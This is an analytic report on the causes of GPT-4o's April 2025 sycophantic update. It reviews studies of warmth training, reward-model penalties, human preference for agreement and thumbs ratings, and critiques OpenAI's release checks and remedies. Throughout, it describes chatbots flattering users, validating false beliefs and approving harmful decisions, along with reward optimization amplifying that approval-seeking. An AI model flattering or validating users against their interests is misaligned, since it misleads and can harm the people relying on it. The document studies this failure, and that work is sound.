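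Automated judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that scoring instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement in a small model by about 3 percentage points, compared with instructions that downplayed them. This effect was far smaller than the one in the simulated therapy conversations.

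### Warmth without an approval reward

If OpenAI's attempt to improve the model's personality made it friendlier, that could have made it sycophantic even without any bias in the thumbs ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this idea on five models, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite the chatbot's responses in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten responses, using only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward or user ratings. Afterwards they asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

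The warm models' error rate rose by about 7 percentage points on plain questions, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by about 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Most of the 11-point increase was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the extra tendency to agree with users accounted for about 4 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost some knowledge.

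Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers retrained three of the models, again including GPT-4o, on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, which suggests that the warm style caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They argue that warm responses should be compared with the original responses, not with ones rewritten in another style. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of the same kind of conversations and found that training on the original responses did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. They blame the mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual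 questions in the tests.

The evidence on sycophancy itself is weak because the models had little room to get worse. Before this training, the three models resisted the user's view on only about 4 to 6% of the sycophancy questions. In the Qwen model, that rate fell from 6.4% to 4.4% after training for warmth and to 4.1% after training on the unmodified responses. Both drops are consistent with the training data having harmed the model, but with rates this low, any additional effect of warmth would be hard to detect.

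Training on cold responses may itself make a model more careful, which would hide any damage from training on the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth. Retraining GPT-4o on the unmodified responses would help separate the effect of warmth from these other effects. Until someone does that, warmth training remains a plausible cause of some of the extra agreement, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

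In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for 13 open models told to play agreeable or disagreeable characters. Playing an agreeable character made some models much more sycophantic, while others changed little or became less sycophantic. This variation between models fits the possibility that the instruction to match the user's vibe affected HH more than earlier versions.

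Rewarding user approval may also cause sycophancy by making models warmer. Meta's users rewarded a warmer tone, and if a warmer tone brings more agreement, a thumbs reward could make a model sycophantic even if users never rewarded agreement for its own sake. Removing the reward would then still remove the sycophancy, although the ratings would show a preference only for friendliness. Meta could test this by asking its three models the false-belief questions that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

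The nearest test is a preliminary run by Shi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for empathy and, to a lesser extent, for length and quality. The model became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic, and its factual recall and honesty declined. The chain predicts changes in this direction, but this was a single run of a small model, and another run could easily give a different result.

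These experiments make it more plausible that another part of the April update could have caused the sycophancy, because supervised fine-tuning on friendlier examples needs no user ratings. OpenAI has not said whether it gave HH such examples. The tests also mostly concerned facts, not praise or validation. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that their warm models affirmed users too readily in conversations about personal problems.

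### Adding a penalty for sycophancy

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested whether part of a reward can limit sycophancy, as OpenAI said its primary reward signal had done before April. About 400 labelled examples were enough to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognize sycophantic responses. They then subtracted the probe's sycophancy score from the ordinary reward, weighting the score so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did.

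The researchers tested the new reward by asking a chatbot to comment on poems. The user said they liked the poem in some prompts and disliked it in others. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote up to 32 comments and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged whether that comment was more positive than one written for a user who had given no opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy by how much more often this was true when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it.

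With an existing reward model called UltraRM, choosing from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts this result when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. When the reward included a penalty for sycophancy, choosing from more comments made the feedback less sycophantic. This supports OpenAI's general idea that losing a check on sycophancy can let a bias elsewhere in the reward take effect.

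Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human bias because it learned only from AI-generated preferences, while UltraRM learned partly from people. They also suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn sycophancy. Either way, a reward model can discourage sycophancy even if nobody designed it to. OpenAI's primary signal may have resembled Starling-RM or UltraRM.

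The experiment is better evidence about restoring a check on sycophancy than about weakening one. Papadatos and Freedman compared the full penalty with none, whereas OpenAI said that its primary signal had lost some influence. Reducing the penalty step by step would show whether sycophancy returns gradually or suddenly. Papadatos and Freedman also selected among finished comments instead of retraining the chatbot. Choosing the best of 32 is light optimization compared with the tens of thousands of candidates in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Training the chatbot against the probe would be a harder test because, as Papadatos and Freedman warn, such probes can be brittle.

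Their measure could also miss indiscriminate praise like HH's. It detects only feedback that changes with the user's opinion, so a chatbot that called every poem brilliant would score as not sycophantic at all. One of the tests that Williams and colleagues used has the same weakness.

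## Studies of whether people approve of agreement

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to approve of bad encouragement. OpenAI's account of the April episode holds only if real users at least sometimes approve of it too. Researchers have looked for this preference in the choices of paid annotators, in experiments on people discussing their own quarrels, and in thumbs ratings of Claude. They usually find it, but it is modest, and its size depends on who judges the answer and what the user has claimed.

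### What annotators rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), is usually cited for the claim that human feedback rewards sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of the two. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked when the other features were equal.

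The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the most favoured feature was chosen only about 56% of the time, and no feature had a larger effect in either direction. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped, but an answer to a mistaken user cannot both be truthful and match the user's beliefs.

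Sharma and colleagues next tested agreement against correction, using 266 common misconceptions. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief. The test therefore shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool outsiders, but it does not measure how much users enjoy hearing that they are right.

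Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to adjust its feedback more to what they wanted to hear. The same reward model can evidently reduce or increase the repetition of mistakes, depending on the method and the prompts. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

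### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, which is closer than factual misconceptions to the business plans and life choices that made HH notorious. They first put about 3,000 requests for advice to 11 models and compared the answers with people's. The models endorsed the user's actions at a rate "48% higher than humans on average".

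Models endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people, who did so 39% of the time. The average gap of 48 is in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. Reading the 48 as a relative increase would put the models' rate at 58%.

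Both rates leave out answers that took no clear position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers remained, so the 87% endorsement rate applies to those answers and not to all replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that models also endorsed users much more often than people did under other ways of counting. It dates the GPT-4o version in the test to November 2024. Even the lowest-scoring model was 38 points above the human rate, so GPT-4o was already endorsing users far more than people do several months before OpenAI added the new thumbs reward.

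Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out whether people like such answers. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had sided against them, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

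| Effect of approval, in points | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 and +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

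Most of these scales ran from 1 to 7. People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to apologize or make amends, so approval and benefit diverged, as they must for Goodhart's law to apply. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

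One of the experiments also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return, while approval of the user raised both. This counts against the idea that users reward agreement only because it tends to come with friendliness.

The study's main weakness is that it compared the approving chatbot with one told to find the person's conduct morally unacceptable. That is harsher than a candid friend would be, and people might have rated a tactful critic as highly as the approving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The preference for approval looks small given such a harsh alternative. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the published confidence interval implies that a random participant from the approving group rated response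 quality higher than one from the disapproving group about 59% of the time.

### When agreement is appropriate

People may prefer agreeable answers because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy in three public datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two chatbots' answers and vote. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

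A language model graded 41,783 interactions in which the user made a claim. It judged whether the claim was valid and scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. On 299 test cases, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

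| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
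| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment support this conclusion, because their annotators rewarded agreement much less, or not at all, when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena fits it less well, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low. Of the three groups, these voters are the most similar to ChatGPT's users.

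The +23.4 margin may be imprecise, because a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to appear in the results. With so few, chance alone could move a margin by about 13 points either way. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won because it was better written. Sharma and colleagues tried to control for such differences in their regression, but these margins are not adjusted for them.

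*ELEPHANT* (2025), a smaller analysis, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This suggests that raters favour answers like "I understand why you feel that way" more reliably than answers like "you were right to do it".

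### Why the studies differ

The results are fairly similar in size, although the measures are not equivalent. Leaving out ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The estimate from the live chats was also about 59%, and Sharma and colleagues' strongest single feature reached 56%. None of these results suggests that people overwhelmingly prefer agreement. The studies differ more in whose judgement they recorded and which kinds of agreement they counted than in the size of their results.

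| Evidence | Who judged | Form of judgement | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, regression | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Better of two answers | Matching the user's beliefs, right or wrong |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Crowdworkers who did not hold the belief | Better of two answers | Endorsing a false belief |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | People with a stake in the conflict | Ratings of one chatbot | Approving of the user's actions |
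| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | Better of two answers | Degree of validation, sorted by validity of the claim |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | Best of four answers | The same |

Whether the rater is a user or a paid annotator probably matters most, because users have a personal stake in the verdict that paid annotators lack. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people reward agreement more in their own conversations, and the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims is consistent with this. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because the two datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more about values.

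A cleaner test would have the user and a stranger judge the same answers. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on a public research chatbot, describes a similar comparison. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' thumbs-down ratings but only 70% of their thumbs-up ratings. The comparison does not show how many of the thumbs-up ratings they disagreed with were for sycophantic replies.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions. Sharma and colleagues counted every match with the user's beliefs, so part of the preference they found may be a reasonable preference for having true beliefs confirmed. Cheng and colleagues counted approval of the user's actions, which is harder to check against facts and closer to what HH did.

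People might rate flattery differently when they judge answers one at a time than when they compare them side by side. Participants in the live chats rated one chatbot without seeing the other, much as ChatGPT users rate a single reply. Seeing a candid answer next to a flattering one might expose the flattery, or it might make the candid answer seem cold. None of these studies collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

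### Who clicks thumbs-up

ChatGPT users rate replies only if they feel like it, whereas participants in an experiment are asked to answer. Users of BlenderBot 3 liked 3.4 to 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%, which are high rates compared with those on Cider Chat and Meta AI. *Reading Between the Lines* found ratings in only 2% of Cider Chat conversations, even though a conversation can contain several replies to rate.

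Which users give feedback depends on how a product collects it. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a voice assistant that asked people whether it had helped. Their yes-or-no answers matched trained annotators' judgements 97.4% of the time, but dissatisfied people often cut the assistant off before it could ask, so satisfied users were overrepresented. By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied feedback that people typed into conversations, and found frequent complaints and little praise in two large collections of chat logs. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, which may mean that some users were praising replies that a developer would not want the model to give.

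Neither pattern favours sycophancy if it affects candid and flattering replies equally. But ratings can favour sycophancy when people who enjoy flattery are more likely to rate it than people who dislike it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in five loves flattering replies and gives 5% of them a thumbs-up, while everyone else dislikes them but gives only 0.25% a thumbs-down. A thousand flattering replies would then receive ten thumbs-ups and two thumbs-downs, so 83% of the ratings would be positive even though 80% of users dislike the replies.

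Conversely, if flattery mildly pleased most people and infuriated a few, the few might supply most of the ratings. A company cannot tell from the ratings alone which case applies. It would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who never rate responses.

### Thumbs ratings of real conversations

The best direct evidence on thumbs ratings comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, which sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers used another Claude model to look for three ways a conversation might work against the user: distorting their view of reality, replacing their own moral judgement, or making personal decisions for them. The first category, the most relevant here, includes conversations in which Claude validated questionable beliefs or confirmed delusions. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, sycophantic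 validation was the most common form of this distortion.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average for all rated conversations. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

Ratings were well below average, however, when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. When users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect only harm that users notice. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory, for example, may not notice any harm because they believe they have learned something.

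This supports OpenAI's claim that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers, using real thumbs ratings rather than a laboratory substitute. It does not show that agreement caused the ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid Claude. People who seek validation from a chatbot may be fond of it and rate it highly whatever it says. The sample also provides no direct evidence about ChatGPT, whose users and replies differ.

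OpenAI has the data for a similar study. A paper on how people use ChatGPT, quoted by National Review, reports that users gave higher ratings to "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice. Sorting the same feedback by whether ChatGPT agreed with the user would test OpenAI's claim that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses.

### How a weak preference can matter

Strong optimization pressure can amplify a preference as small as 59 to 41 enough to produce a model like HH. If raters choose agreement over correction 59% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns an agreement gap of about 0.36. The table uses the formula from the earlier worked example to illustrate the effect of this gap, again for an invented model that starts by agreeing with 20% of false beliefs and trains at a pressure of 10.

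| Raters choose agreement | Agreement gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 59% of the time | +0.36 | about 90% |
| 52.5% of the time | +0.10 | about 40% |
| 48% of the time | −0.08 | about 10% |

Under strong pressure, a small majority for agreement can have as much effect as a large one under weak pressure, and whether a majority exists matters more than its size. Like the earlier example, this calculation simplifies the rewards. Real reward models also score truthfulness, clarity and much else, which can cancel a small preference for agreement. That is one reason Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy fall. On a factual question, raters who value truth can weigh it against their liking for agreement, but they have less to go on when the question is whether a novel is brilliant.

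Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even a justified preference for agreement could mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, the model may learn to reward agreement itself, including when the user is wrong. The researchers did not test this by training a model on the three datasets.

In their experiment on scoring instructions for automated judges, the researchers found a small bias that grew during training. One set of instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The difference in inappropriate agreement between instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and instructions that downplayed them grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000. The effect was still small after 1,000 steps, even though the researchers had chosen values likely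 to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

*Who's in Charge?* found no such growth with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It used the model to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into the behaviours under study. Choosing from more replies made the behaviours neither much more common nor much less. At Anthropic, then, users' thumbs ratings favoured these conversations, while a standard reward model was roughly neutral. If OpenAI's signals were similar, adding a thumbs reward would have encouraged sycophancy where the older signal did not. But OpenAI says its primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, which a neutral signal would not have done.

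Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase in a single late stage was 11.7 points, when one model was trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which didn't involve anyone's approval.

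This is good evidence against treating human preferences as the source of all sycophancy, and it fits the signs that GPT-4o flattered people before April. It is weaker evidence about HH, because the three models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than thumbs ratings, and because OpenAI has to explain why sycophancy increased between two releases of a model that had already been through all the usual stages.

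Bhattacharjee and colleagues, like the MIT researchers who studied chatbot memory, found that information about the user can increase agreement without any change to the reward. They gave 14 already trained models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than without a profile.

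## Why the checks before release did not stop the update

Before release, OpenAI had several chances to notice that HH was sycophantic, and some of its staff did. OpenAI released HH anyway because trial users liked it and none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy.

### What each check measured

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check that it ran on candidates for a ChatGPT update.

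| Check | What it measured | Result for HH | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" | OpenAI did not say |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes |
| Hands-on testing | In-house experts' impressions from using the model | "Slightly off", according to some testers | Not by itself |
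| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers, and usage | Users liked it | A good result outweighed the testers' doubts |

In an offline evaluation, a developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts before releasing it to users. OpenAI used the scores as a proxy for usefulness. The behaviour tests were among those that looked good, which is odd because users complained about the model's behaviour within two days of its release. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the scoring rules. Perhaps few prompts came from people hoping for praise. The graders may also have preferred warm, enthusiastic answers, in which case flattery would have raised the updated model's score.

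OpenAI could block a release based on its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The person who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication was not malicious and had not asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations involving suicide or health, which were closer to this case, but it did not say whether those tests included people who announce a dangerous decision and expect congratulations. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

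OpenAI reserved its most demanding testing, such as red teaming (testers try to make a model misbehave), for potentially frontier models and risky new products. It expected April's update to be "fairly subtle". Its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

### What the testers noticed

Before each launch, experienced model designers talk to the candidate model. OpenAI wants these "vibe checks" to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, and the vibe checks did so with HH.

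Accounts differ on how clearly the testers described the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the check and was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

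Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a formal finding. The newspaper reports that the channel existed before the release decision but gives no date. Current and former staff may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were, because they were interviewed after the problem was known. Still, three people recalled the channel, and OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague. If the newspaper is right, the people who approved HH could have learned what was wrong with it by asking the team.

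### Testing approval with approval

In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, HH. They preferred its responses. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times.

OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings as a reward, so the thumbs ratings in that trial were not an independent check. If a model learns to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, it will get them the same way in the trial. The trial could not show that users liked replies that were bad for them.

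Return visits are a somewhat more independent measure, because OpenAI has not said that it trained HH on them. Turley told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, a decision that was controversial among researchers. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure within the company.

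But OpenAI had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it means that a rise in daily visits could be a good or a bad sign.

A rough calculation shows how little anyone could learn about sycophancy from the trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten is badly sycophantic. Also suppose that sycophantic candidates win their trials 90% of the time and the others 80%, because flattery pleases some users, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic candidates and 20% of the others.

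| What OpenAI knows | Chance that the candidate is sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It won the trial | 11% |
| It won the trial and made testers uneasy | 27% |

The update's success in the trial slightly increases the suspicion that it was sycophantic. The testers' unease more than doubles that suspicion, and the trial result is no reason to discount their unease. A good trial result is evidence against other faults, such as often failing to answer, but OpenAI used it to settle a doubt about behaviour that users might enjoy.

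### Picking the most popular candidate

HH was the trial users' favourite among a handful of finalists, so by choosing it OpenAI optimized for approval again. Suppose that quality and flattery vary independently along bell curves among five finalists, and that approval depends equally on both. On average, the most popular of the five will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the typical candidate in both quality and flattery.

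Choosing one of five candidates exerts little pressure compared with reinforcement learning. But the primary reward signal could still penalize flattering replies during training, whereas at this later stage, by OpenAI's account, only the testers' impressions could count against a flattering model. The effect could also have built up over the five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness that OpenAI had released since May 2024. If OpenAI chose each one partly for its popularity and based the next candidates on it, flattery could have risen a little each time. That might help explain why GG was already sycophantic, though OpenAI has not said how it chose the earlier updates.

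OpenAI could have asked Model Behavior to try the other finalists and released one that users liked slightly less and testers liked more. It described only a choice between launching the update and withholding it.

### Doubts that could not block a launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It seemed to Willison that the biggest mistake was going with the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

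The process favoured release, because a tester's unease could not stop a launch the way a failed safety evaluation could, and nobody had to explain that unease before going ahead. OpenAI had to weigh a vague impression against metrics that all favoured HH. Those metrics looked like independent evidence, but thumbs ratings, paired preferences and return visits could all rise for the same reason.

Giving testers a veto could block good updates, because people who know a model well may dislike any change to its tone. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. A weaker rule, requiring someone to find out what felt off before launch, would have been enough in April. For example, the testers could have compared HH's and GG's answers to the same hundred messages. That would probably have taken days, about as long as the rollback and emergency meeting.

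After releasing HH, OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days. This exposed the flattery because it was blatant and users complained loudly, but it would have missed harm that users did not notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

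### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

Some AI experts told the New York Times they were astounded that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The omission is harder to excuse because OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

OpenAI also knew of the risk. It acknowledged that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the newspaper reports that work on sycophancy tests had begun before HH. As early as 2020, OpenAI's policy researchers debated the risks of Replika, an app that used the company's language model to power chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, one of those researchers, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about emotional dependence, which is a different problem from a reward based on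 thumbs ratings.

OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The available tests had the same gap, since most of them covered agreement with a user's beliefs rather than praise or validation. Georgetown Law notes that questions such as "Isn't my startup idea genius?" have no objectively correct answer to test against.

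This defence explains why OpenAI might have built the wrong test, but not why it had none. The company had already studied its users' emotional attachment and had seen the emails that reached Altman in March. Within 14 weeks of its May post, it published sycophancy scores for a new model. Even allowing for its head start, that speed suggests OpenAI lacked a test more because of its priorities than because one was hard to build.

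Georgetown Law also cites a 10 April Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. That may reflect the company's priorities that spring, but it does not explain HH, because more time would not have helped with a test that was not on the list.

### Whether a test would have caught HH

Adler raised the question of what a sycophancy test would have shown, and the answer depends on the test. Georgetown Law lists two public test sets that OpenAI could have used, one from Anthropic and one that accompanied the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues.

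| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Would HH have stood out? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's set | Giving opinions that match the views of the user described in the prompt | Unclear, because few complaints were about opinions on politics or philosophy |
| Sharma and colleagues, factual questions | Dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it or suggests another | Unclear, for a similar reason |
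| Sharma and colleagues, feedback on work | Kinder feedback when the user says they like the work | Perhaps, but praise given to everyone would not count |
| HH and GG compared on requests for advice | More unearned praise or approval from HH | Probably |

OpenAI could have run the comparison in the last row with existing methods. It had both models, could have written the prompts in an afternoon, and could have had people or another model grade the answers. Cheng and colleagues did not publish their benchmark of how much models validate users when giving personal advice until May 2025, after the rollback.

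The mix of prompts would have mattered as much as the scoring. In the earlier invented example, GG flatters in 20% of replies and HH in 50%. With 100 prompts for each model, that 30-point gap would be obvious, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points. But if only ten of the 100 prompts invited flattery and neither model flattered on the rest, the test would find about two flattering replies from GG and five from HH, too few to tell the models apart.

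In real conversations, sycophancy varies by topic. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If a change affected only those two topics, an average across all topics would show little of it.

Standard tests can also miss serious harm, as they did in the 2024 experiments with simulated users who rewarded bad advice. HH was easier to detect because it flattered many people openly. An off-the-shelf test might still have missed it, but a direct comparison with GG on personal and creative requests would very likely have caught it. GG would also have scored badly, so OpenAI would still have needed a rule for what to do with a bad score.

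### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and list known limitations when it announced updates.

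| What went wrong in April | OpenAI's remedy | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests did not cover sycophancy | New sycophancy evaluations | Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| The A/B test measured approval | Measure sycophancy in live trials as well | Reductions from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
| OpenAI chose the most popular finalist | None in the May 2025 list | None |
| Testers' doubts could not block a launch | Qualitative concerns can now block one | A public commitment |

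The scores are in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from August 2025. On the offline test, gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, scored 0.040, slightly better than gpt-5-main.

The offline score fell 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, from 0.145 to 0.052, close to the 69 to 75% drop in live use. This is encouraging because it suggests that the offline test predicts how the model behaves with real people. The card does not define the scale. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article published by PCWPlus in October 2026, takes 0.145 to mean that 14.5% of responses were sycophantic, but the score could equally be an average severity.

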